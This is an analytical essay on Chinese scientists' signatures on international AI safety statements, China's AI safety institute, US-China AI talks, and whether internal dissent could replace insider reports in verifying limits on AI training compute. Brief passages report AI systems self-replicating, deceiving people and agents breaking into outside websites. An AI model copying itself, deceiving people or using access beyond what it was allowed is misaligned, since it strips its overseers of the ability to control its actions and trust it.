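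At a July 2024 meeting on economic and social policy, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the Party did not say which risks it meant. Its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official came closer to the scientists' worries when he called in the Party newspaper, *People's Daily*, for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

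The leadership's language then became more specific. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top committee, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2025 the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan again called for an international safety framework, and the premier, Li Qiang, told the World AI Conference that countries should agree on one as soon as possible. A year later Xi opened the conference himself, calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and saying that AI must always stay under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he repeated the point about human control to Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

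So a Chinese scientist who signs a warning about loss of control in 2026 agrees with the head of state. The differences are in what the scientists want governments to do about it:

| Subject | Chinese government | Joint statements |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A general principle, with national monitoring and emergency response | Red lines that developers must show their systems will not cross |
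| Tests before release | Required since 2023, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output | Required for dangerous abilities, with independent auditors |
| Other countries' AI | A framework led by the United Nations | Research into ways for states to check one another's claims |
| Countries with weak rules | Opposition to technological barriers and unilateral sanctions | Loss of access to global markets |
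| Open models | Encouragement | Registration of powerful copies, and no dangerous biological data in training |

The scientists go further in every row, and in the last two their positions conflict with official policy. The chair's statement of the 2026 conference included support for open-source development, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Signatories have also disagreed with each other about open-source development. In February 2025 Fu Ying, who had signed in Beijing and Venice, argued in the *South China Morning Post* that open models are safer than closed ones because more people can find the faults. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a convener of both meetings.

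### Are they objecting to anything?

The case for reading the signatures as dissent is that the scientists' requests conflicted with the government's priorities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the people behind CnAISDA as a minority among policymakers who care mostly about development and competitiveness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook foreign markets. Its chief executive soon met Li Qiang and Xi, and the leadership pushed for AI to spread through the economy quickly. Asking for audits and delayed releases in that climate meant asking the government to accept slower growth.

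Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went furthest in October 2025, when they signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. None of the Chinese leaders MIRI quotes has proposed anything similar. Both men signed the London statement in April 2026 under their university's name.

It is hard to find a decision that the signatories want Beijing to reverse. Sakharov's 1961 note opposed a decision Khrushchev had just made, whereas the IDAIS signatories address governments and developers in general. The organisers say Chinese officials welcomed the Beijing red lines. Eleven of the 25 or more Chinese signatories hold state or advisory posts or work for state-backed laboratories. Asking for stricter rules than the government has adopted is an objection only in a weak sense, since lobbyists routinely do the same.

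Chinese scientists have been much blunter when someone else was to blame. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Within about a day, 122 Chinese scientists signed a letter on social media that called the experiment crazy. They asked regulators to investigate and said the experiment's ethics review had existed in name only, which came close to criticising the officials responsible for such reviews.

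The scientists and the government were soon on the same side. Health officials ordered an investigation immediately, and a court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime in China since 2021. The state's position had been less clear for a few hours, because the website of *People's Daily* praised the experiment before deleting the article. Even so, the signatories were condemning one man who had acted largely in secret. The letter's influence is hard to measure, because officials had their own reasons to act at once. It supplied no new evidence, since foreigners had already learned of the experiment from He himself.

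A similar letter about AI would name a Chinese company whose model had crossed a red line and ask regulators to stop it. The IDAIS statements do neither. The Fudan researchers who reported that an Alibaba model could copy itself came closest, but they published this as a research finding and did not accuse Alibaba.

### Advice from insiders

Singer and colleagues make the best case that the signatures are advice. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, they call the leading figures "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their connections to move an idea into policy. They write that academics in China are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, which would make the signatories unusually well placed to influence it.

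Xue Lan chaired the committee that advised the science ministry on the ethical norms it published in 2021. Those norms already required that AI always be under human control, a rule Xi was still repeating in 2026. By 2019, Fu had led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance. These people had been advising the government for years before IDAIS first met, and they did not need foreign co-signatories to get a hearing.

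Sakharov had to improvise his approaches to Khrushchev after Kurchatov's death, whereas Xue and Zeng have regular seats on advisory bodies. Like Kurchatov, Fu is a senior insider who can vouch for a cause in language that officials trust.

Reading the statements as advice also explains why they are so polite, since people who expect officials to consult them again do not accuse the government in public. It explains less well why the scientists sign with foreigners, because a private memorandum would reach the State Council just as easily. Foreign agreement may strengthen their case at home. If Bengio, Hinton and Yao all support the same red line, an official who worries that restraint would only help the Americans has some evidence that influential people on the other side want it too. The scientists might also sign to persuade foreign governments, which they cannot do with a private memorandum.

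This reading's weakness is that it relies mostly on who the signatories are. Leaders can ignore close advisers for a long time, and the people who built CnAISDA had a strong incentive to describe themselves to interviewers as influential.

### Useful to the state

Singer and colleagues also give the best reasons to think the signatures serve diplomacy. They conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and it had no staff or budget of its own when they wrote. Its British counterpart, which tests models, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. Its name also depends on the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

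The document that CnAISDA handed out at its launch is worded with the same care. In the English version, scientists and governments should "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning of such systems, without thresholds. This makes it a weaker commitment, because a Chinese laboratory could be caught crossing a threshold, though the difference may be an accident of translation.

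A statement can also suit several governments if it is aimed at somebody else. In the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), the American Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors. They wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, as did the IDAIS signatories in London two months later. Neither text raises the possibility that a state might have a biological weapons programme. The one restraint in the NTI statement that would bind the two countries' own laboratories is never to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

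A text can be diplomatically useful and still sincere. Khrushchev approved Sakharov's popular article of 1958 because it embarrassed the Americans, but Sakharov believed what he wrote. Beijing has comparable reasons to welcome the AI statements. They present China as a responsible power and demand the most from the companies with the most advanced models, which are mainly American. They also keep Chinese institutions in touch with foreign colleagues at a time of American trade restrictions. Several signatories are leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States has put on its trade blacklist.

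Sakharov counted the victims of Soviet tests along with the rest, so a reader could use his article against the Soviet government. To use the IDAIS statements against a Chinese laboratory, however, a reader would first have to show from other evidence that it had crossed a line.

The 1958 article also shows that such agreement can be brief. Khrushchev tolerated Sakharov's opinion while the Soviet Union was not testing, but he resumed testing within months. Chinese leaders have not yet had to choose publicly between a joint statement and a Chinese system they badly wanted, so their toleration is little evidence of how they would choose.

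But Yao repeated the warnings in Shanghai, which he would have had little reason to do if the statements were only for foreigners. In June 2025, again in China, he said that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. Most likely, the leading signatories believe what they sign and hope officials will listen, while the government lets them sign because doing so does it little harm and helps China abroad.

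### How the advisers built CnAISDA

The Oxford statement can hardly have shaped the Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out in the same month as the Oxford meeting. In early November 2023 China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration about the risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to this summit, because it gave Chinese experts an example to copy and a group to join.

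In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese institute on a panel at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists said they liked the idea. The next month the Party adopted its goal of an AI safety system. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The government joined the main groups in one network rather than choosing a winner, and the network launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

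CnAISDA was founded in February 2025, not in June as MIRI states. Fu published an article about the launch on 12 February, and Singer and colleagues reprinted a document that CnAISDA had shared at the event in Paris. MIRI cites their study, which came out on 16 June, and may have used its publication month as the founding date.

The order of events is good evidence that a small group got the institution it wanted, CnAISDA. Yao, Xue and Zeng all became leading figures in it, and Fu, whose name was not on its website, announced it to the world. The same sequence is much weaker evidence that their signatures on joint statements helped. Bletchley, the foreign institutes and the group's old connections would explain CnAISDA even if IDAIS had never met, and France and India set up similar networks at about the same time.

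The closest match in wording is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a state standards committee on cybersecurity published in September 2024. Among future dangers, it listed AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. The Beijing signatories had made self-replication and power seeking their first two red lines six months earlier, and had presented them to officials. The similarity is consistent with influence, but foreign researchers had been writing about both dangers for years, and the committee could have read their work directly.

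Singer and colleagues suggest another possible effect. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. A Chinese industry alliance, guided by the industry ministry, later produced its own version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which later supplied two IDAIS signatories, is one of the bodies that could develop these promises further. However, the idea came from the companies' promise in Seoul, and the Chinese version is voluntary.

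In 2025 Singer and colleagues left open whether CnAISDA could turn its standing into rules for Chinese laboratories. They proposed that year's World AI Conference as an early test of whether top leaders would take frontier safety seriously and make concrete commitments. Li Qiang did take up the subject, and his most concrete proposal was a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was still encouraging foreign business leaders to support it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The organisation is a real commitment, but it does not oblige any Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

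The advisers have probably helped to change how Chinese leaders talk about AI. They have also created an institution and perhaps encouraged some voluntary promises. Their signatures may have helped by keeping them in contact with the foreign discussion, but these events can be explained without the signatures.

### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first talks, added to trade negotiations, took place in New York on 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American side. A few days later, Xi and Trump agreed in Washington to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government calls the talks an AI dialogue, and the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S.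 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The reports of the September meeting name only officials. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions He, Bessent and the American trade representative. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, a commerce ministry spokesman said China would follow up through the same trade consultations. Some of the scientists from Tsinghua and CnAISDA may have advised the delegation privately, but the reports list no signatory as a participant.

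The Chinese signatories may have had more contact with officials through unofficial dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, reported on the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") after speaking to people close to the negotiations and to an unnamed central figure in unofficial talks between the two countries. It expected negotiators to begin with a shared scale of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

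The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting and agreed-upon tripwires two years earlier. Bessent also wanted to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The London statement covers the second topic. But governments had a more immediate reason to worry in 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal.

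Results have been modest so far. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this. The agreement would extend a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The details of the incident channel were also unsettled shortly before the meeting. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

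The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This has been one of the scientists' main requests since the Oxford meeting, but it was still a suggestion from outside the talks.

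### What a permitted signature tells outsiders

Foreign governments do learn something from the signatures. York complained that Americans in the early 1960s had no idea who Sakharov was, but any American official can now find out that Yao, Xue and Zeng take catastrophic risks seriously. Their concern is more believable because they express it in China as well as abroad. An American who wants a Chinese expert to check a proposal for an incident channel knows whom to contact, though the Chinese state has some say over who responds.

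How the state itself will behave is another matter. Call a state restrained if it would hold back its own laboratories from a dangerous system even when this meant falling behind a rival. Suppose that outsiders think China is as likely to be restrained as not. Suppose also that a restrained state would let its scientists sign a general warning 90 per cent of the time, and an unrestrained one 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is restrained, given a signature, is

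(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The signature has raised outsiders' estimate of the chance that the state is restrained from 50 per cent to about 53. These figures are invented, but an unrestrained state would also be very likely to sign, because signing makes it look responsible, may encourage its rivals to slow down, and doesn't give anyone the right to inspect its laboratories.

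Now suppose that the state admits foreign instruments, as the Soviet Union did when it let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. A restrained state might do this 60 per cent of the time, because even an innocent government has secrets to protect. An unrestrained state might do it only 10 per cent of the time, hoping to hide what matters. The probability of restraint becomes

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86.

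The instruments are better evidence of restraint than the signature. A restrained state is less likely to allow the instruments than the signature, but it is six times as likely as an unrestrained state to allow them. For the signature, that ratio is only 9 to 8.

Chinese scientists have signed five IDAIS statements, but the signatures are not independent evidence, because one standing decision to tolerate such meetings would produce all five. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds by (9/8)⁵, or about 1.8, and raise the probability to 64 per cent. Instead, each signature after the first mainly shows outsiders that the decision still stands.

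A ban on signing would be more informative than permission to sign. On the same figures, a restrained state forbids signatures 10 per cent of the time and an unrestrained one 20 per cent, so a ban would lower the probability that the state is restrained from 50 to 33 per cent. Outsiders should therefore pay more attention when familiar names disappear from the lists than when they keep appearing, although scientists also drop out because they are busy or ill.

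The 80 per cent figure may be too cynical. An unrestrained state might block signatures to avoid embarrassment later, when foreigners or its own officials quote the statement. If such a state allowed signatures only 40 per cent of the time, a signature would raise the probability of restraint to about 69 per cent. The right figure depends on how specific the statement is. A general call for human control could hardly embarrass anyone, but a statement that set a numerical threshold and named the Chinese models near it would be awkward for a state that meant to ignore it. For the same reason, outsiders learned more from the Fudan paper on Alibaba's model than they would have from another general warning. The finding was unwelcome to a major Chinese company, and the paper's best-known co-author, Pan Xudong, signed the next IDAIS statement in Shanghai seven months later.

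Official talks may add to what outsiders know. Former American officials said in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Negotiators reveal things by what they ask about and what they refuse to discuss. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Each side would still test its own models.

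## Could internal dissent replace insider reports under an AI agreement?

No government has agreed to limit the computing power used to train an AI model, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such a limit. Their proposals rely partly on insiders who report violations. An authoritarian state would find an agreement much easier to accept if objections raised at home could serve the same purpose, because its citizens would have no reason to inform on it to foreigners.

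Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. The largest runs had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the strictest proposals. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and make states register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

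### What the proposals expect of insiders

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. It groups whistleblowers with satellites and customs records as sources a government can use without the other side's consent. Its precedent is the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Reports from three insiders led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch, and the SEC paid them $83 million. But those insiders reported an American bank to the American government, which is very different from reporting one's own government to a rival.

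Insiders matter most in the near term, because the technical methods for verifying compliance are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in under a year, while most of the other approaches needed years of research. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), meters on chips and cryptographic proofs of compliance still do not exist at the standard a regulator would need.

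*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each meant to give evidence of compliance on its own. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

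Baker and colleagues also worked out who would know about each kind of violation. Builders, electricity suppliers and purchasing staff could all notice a secret data centre. A false declaration about a known data centre might be visible only to the researchers involved, the people running the cluster and the officials who gave the order. That group could still be large, since the published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government could choose a much smaller team, vet it and watch it closely, and AI systems that do engineering work may let the team shrink further.

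Insiders may also be the main way to find runs that a developer has spread across many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who links small groups of chips through ordinary broadband. With 23 groups of 16 H100 chips, costing about $19 million, and connections of 300 megabits a second, the developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Each group would be just small enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft. Such a run might last up to two years, and the longer it lasts, the more likely somebody is to report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly effective against non-state evaders but gives them a low rating against states.

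### Where reporting abroad is a crime

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, but it can be life, and Article 113 allows the death penalty when the harm is particularly grave. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, notes in passing that espionage is a crime nearly everywhere.

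Baker and colleagues focus on how an insider could send a report. Encrypted messaging does not protect an engineer if the state controls her computer or films her office. They therefore want the inspected state to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifiers guard. All visits would last equally long so that nobody outside could tell who had talked. Inside, an employee could read her laboratory's declarations about her own work, on a screen hidden from both sides' officials, and say whether they were true. She could expose a violation without knowing of it, for example by reporting that her cluster was busy in March when the declaration said it was idle.

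The state could leave key people off the list or coach the ones it sent, though verifiers could check the names against publications and normal staffing. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews, but warn that a determined state may physically stop employees from contacting inspectors. All these visits require the state's cooperation, so they can happen only if the state has already decided to let its citizens inform on it.

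MIRI's drafters point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the nuclear safeguards system would protect an informant from her own government. Article X of their draft would therefore forbid states to prosecute, dismiss or threaten anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and would require them to offer informants and their families asylum. The drafters left out rewards because a government might see these as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

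Ordinary whistleblower laws were written for an easier case, in which a firm breaks the rules and the government wants to know about it. The typical example in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* is an employee who reports her employer's crime to the authorities. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting reports of violations of American state and federal law. The G20, which includes China and Russia, has endorsed principles on whistleblowing. According to HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, these call on members to set up channels with one another and penalise retaliation, but they are not binding.

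### An engineer finds a hidden training run

Suppose that a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and that a Chinese laboratory has 2,400 H100 chips in a registered data centre. Each chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that. In a day the laboratory can do

2,400 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The laboratory starts a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP but declares that it is using the chips to answer customers' questions. The run passes the limit on day 12 and will finish on day 120. On day 20, when the run is about two-thirds over the limit, an engineer notices that the cluster is saving copies of a model in training.

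| What she does | What her government learns | What the partner states learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains to her employer | Nothing, unless the firm tells it | Nothing | Managers know on day 21 |
| Writes to a ministry | That the firm is over the limit, and who objected | Nothing, unless the government tells them | The ministry knows by about day 25 |
| Signs an international statement | That she worries about large training runs | That she worries about large training runs | Probably after the run has finished |
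| Reports to the treaty body | What she reported, and perhaps clues to her identity | That a particular site may be over the limit | About day 25, with inspectors a day after both governments agree to send them |

If the managers stop the run on day 30, it will have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the firm will still have a partly trained model and a false declaration on file. If a ministry needs until day 50 to investigate, the run will stop at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both outcomes are much better than a finished run, though the partner states know nothing about the run in either case.

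The statement does the least, and it comes too late, because the gaps between IDAIS meetings have ranged from nearly five months to more than ten and the run has only 100 days left. Even if a meeting took place the following week, the statement would not name her laboratory.

Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, so both would get an insider's report at about the same time. An inspection needs the agreement of both, because they are the only initial members of the council that decides. Once the council calls for an inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site.

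Now suppose the Chinese leadership ordered the run. An engineer who complains to her employer reaches people who are following instructions, and if she writes to the ministry, the state learns only that one of its engineers objects. If she reports the run to Washington instead, the leadership can refuse the inspection and look for the source. Washington would still have her account, and the refusal would make it more credible. A refusal is usually weak evidence, as it was at Sary Shagan, but a government that has signed a treaty accepting inspections has less excuse for refusing one.

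### The argument for substitution

The best case for letting objections at home replace reports to the treaty body has four premises:

1. The objection reaches someone with the power to stop the violation.
2. That person did not order it.
3. The person stops the violation.
4. The partner states can see that it has stopped.

If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent.

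An internal complaint has to reach someone with the power to act on it. When a firm breaks the rules, its managers can bury a complaint, and local officials may protect a company that brings them jobs and prestige. Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local officials in the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak. A government can get around this by letting employees write directly to a national regulator and paying them to do it. In 2019 China's State Council told regulators to set up systems for insiders to report serious violations, with rewards and protection, and rules from 2021 allow the market regulator to pay up to a million yuan for a case. But if the leadership itself ordered the violation, an engineer who does not know this may think she is warning the leaders about a rogue laboratory.

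A leader who did not order a Chinese firm to violate the agreement may still be pleased that it did, since a model ahead of the American ones is a national asset. The argument for relying on internal dissent therefore needs a leader who would give up that advantage. However, a firm that lies to foreign inspectors is probably lying to its own government too, and Beijing does not tolerate powerful firms that escape its control. In 2020 it halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

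If the leadership ordered the run, internal dissent can work only by changing the leadership's mind. Leaders do change their minds, as Khrushchev did about a partial test ban. The order may also have come from lower down than it seems, as in Alibek's account of the official who undercut Gorbachev's decree on biological weapons. An objection that got past that official could have achieved a great deal. Dissent might therefore work under some leaderships, but a partner state could not count on it.

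If the ministry orders the firm to stop, the chips go back to serving customers, but anyone with access can copy the half-trained model's files in an afternoon. The Soviet Union could show foreigners a dismantled radar, but a laboratory cannot prove that it kept no copy of a file. The treaty's limit on computing power reduces this risk, because a model stopped at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is much less dangerous than the one planned, and finishing it would take the same chips and many of the same staff. When the leadership itself ordered the violation, the obstacle to stopping it is more likely to be a subordinate with a stake in the project, as Slavsky had in the duplicate test of 1962.

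*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. A violation that a ministry has quietly corrected looks the same from abroad as one that never happened or one that is still going on. The government also has a reason not to disclose the violation, since an admission could bring sanctions.

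A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring governments to declare the violations they find, with lighter penalties for those that do. If a ministry declared the engineer's case and showed inspectors the cluster's records, the partners would learn roughly what she could have told them, perhaps a month later. So the argument can work for violations by firms. But a government that intends to cheat could declare its firms' violations to earn trust for its own denials. The Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar did not mean Moscow would be truthful about biological weapons.

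Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a state with ample resources, because treaty partners most need to guard against such a state. The argument for replacing insider reports with internal dissent fails in that case. A partner state cannot rely on dissent just for the other cases, because it does not know in advance whether a firm or a government is being dishonest, and at first it hears nothing either way.

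### Do people who object at home become leakers?

Hirschman began his essay on East Germany by treating leaving and protesting as competing options. East Germans could leave through Berlin until 1961, and later the government expelled some of its critics and let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners. This helps explain why East Germany had a weaker opposition than Poland, whose dissidents had no second Polish state to take them in.

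In 1989 leaving and protest began to reinforce each other. Thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and the West German embassy in Prague, and television showed them going. This alarmed people who wanted to stay, and crowds in Leipzig shouted "We're staying here" and demanded reform.

Leaking, like leaving, lets an unhappy insider bypass the authorities, although a leaker may stay in her job. If internal dissent can substitute for leaking, a government that listens to objections will have fewer leaks, because an engineer whose ministry stops the training run she objected to has nothing left to report.

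Internal dissent can also reduce leaks when the government ignores the objections, because it learns whom to remove from secret work, as the Soviet authorities removed Sakharov in 1968. Suppose that 300 people know about a forbidden training run. Ten of them are uneasy and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, while each of the others has a 0.05 per cent chance. The chance of at least one report is then 48 per cent. If the ten write to the ministry and it transfers them all, the chance falls below 14 per cent. An internal channel that looks like a concession to critics may therefore make a secret programme harder to expose.

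If objecting and leaking help each other, objecting prepares people to leak. Someone who has written a memorandum has already collected the facts and found out which colleagues agree. If no one replies, she has also learned that the official route does not work. Jiang Yanyong and the Soviet dissidents who wrote to the United Nations both went to outsiders after their official appeals went unanswered. Sakharov is a counterexample, because he became a public critic but never leaked.

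Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the ministry responds to the first people who object. If it fixes the problem, others will write to it too. If it ignores them, some will look for another audience, and if it punishes them quickly enough, most will say nothing. A government has good reasons to fix problems that people report at firms, but to punish people who complain about its own secret projects.

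### What rewards might do to objections

Szilard wanted to pay informants a million dollars, and Wasil and colleagues also recommend financial incentives. Rewards should make each person more likely to report. Suppose again that 300 people know about the run, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 45 per cent. If rewards double each person's chance, the figure rises to 70 per cent. But if a government that knows about the rewards cuts the team to 100, the figure falls to 33 per cent, which is lower than it was without rewards.

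Rewards for insider reports could also discourage internal complaints. An official who receives a complaint would have to wonder whether its author is about to sell the same information abroad. The safe response would be to call in the security services, and after one or two such cases nobody would complain. A reward tied to the size of the penalty, like the SEC's, would also give an insider a reason to wait while the violation grows, even though an objection on day 20 would do the most good.

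Shrinking teams and intimidating engineers would both have drawbacks for a government trying to prevent leaks. A team of 100 will take longer to train a model than a team of 300, which gives inspectors more time. A government that frightens its engineers into silence also stops hearing from them about firms that deceive it. China's leaders faced a similar problem in 2003, when officials hid bad news about SARS from the capital. The possibility of an outside report can also strengthen an internal objection, because a minister who knows that an engineer could go to the inspectors has a reason to act sooner. Most of the company insiders whom the SEC has rewarded had first raised the problem inside their firms, so rewards have not stopped employees of American companies from objecting internally. However, American companies cannot imprison their employees, so this evidence may not apply to authoritarian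 states.

For violations by firms, rewards paid by the national regulator seem better, since informants would not have to deal with foreigners. For violations by governments, MIRI's drafters were probably right to leave money out. A million dollars is little use to someone who cannot leave the country, and offering it would help officials describe every informant as a paid agent.

### Making the report lawful

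Under a clause like MIRI's Article X, as under Rotblat's proposal, the engineer's report to the treaty body would no longer be a leak. China might not have to repeal Article 111, which punishes people who supply secrets illegally, because a treaty and a short implementing law could make such reports legal.

The harder problem for an insider is that she must trust the government she is accusing. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but also requires it to withhold nothing from the United States and China. Only a few people could know what one cluster was doing in a given week, so Beijing could often work out who wrote the report. Retaliation would break the treaty, but the council that rules on violations decides by consensus, and China has a seat on it. Researchers' home state may also observe their interviews. Scher and Thiergart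 wanted interviews held in neutral places with guarantees of safety.

*Article X*, a version for many countries on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of the council order an inspection. This removes the accused state's veto but makes the treaty harder for Beijing or Washington to sign.

The treaty body could protect the engineer better by asking to inspect her data centre along with four others chosen at random, so that the visit did not point to her. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country, so one report would use up a quarter of them. The draft also provides for monitoring the employment of researchers who used to do restricted work, so the body could check whether informants were losing their jobs.

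Asylum helps only those who can get out, and distance protects them less than it used to. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression*, AI systems can identify anonymous whistleblowers in exile and map their contacts. ECNL (2026) warns that such tools also make repression across borders harder to detect, which makes it harder to hold governments accountable.

The most promising provision in the MIRI draft requires each country to set up its own reporting channels that work together with the treaty body's. If this meant that the inspectors automatically received a copy of any complaint to the Chinese regulator, the engineer would not have to choose between loyalty and disclosure. She could write to her own ministry, as Sakharov did, and the partners would still find out. The ministry could hold back awkward complaints, but the treaty body could test for this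 with a version of Szilard's game of hidden bombs. It could have volunteers file invented complaints, known only to the body, and count how many arrived. If the ministry could not tell the invented complaints from the real ones, it would have to pass on nearly all of them to avoid being caught.

Governments that want to keep a secret option would refuse such a channel, and their refusal would be some evidence of that intent. Even where governments accepted it, some engineers would distrust it. Szilard foresaw the same problem in the Soviet Union.

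### Joint measurement

Scientists can also use their influence at home to get monitoring instruments admitted, as Velikhov did with the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, without anyone having to inform on others. Yao or Xue could, within the rules, recommend to the State Council that Chinese and American engineers test such equipment on each other's data centres.

The simplest measures need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors might rerun random pieces of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, or use power consumption to estimate whether the declared jobs account for all the work done.

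Suppose that power meters could account for 95 per cent of the work in the engineer's laboratory, which has a data centre of 100,000 chips. The remaining 5 per cent would equal the work of 5,000 chips, and the forbidden run needs only 2,400. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring devices outside the chips suit agreements in which a small undeclared share does not matter much.

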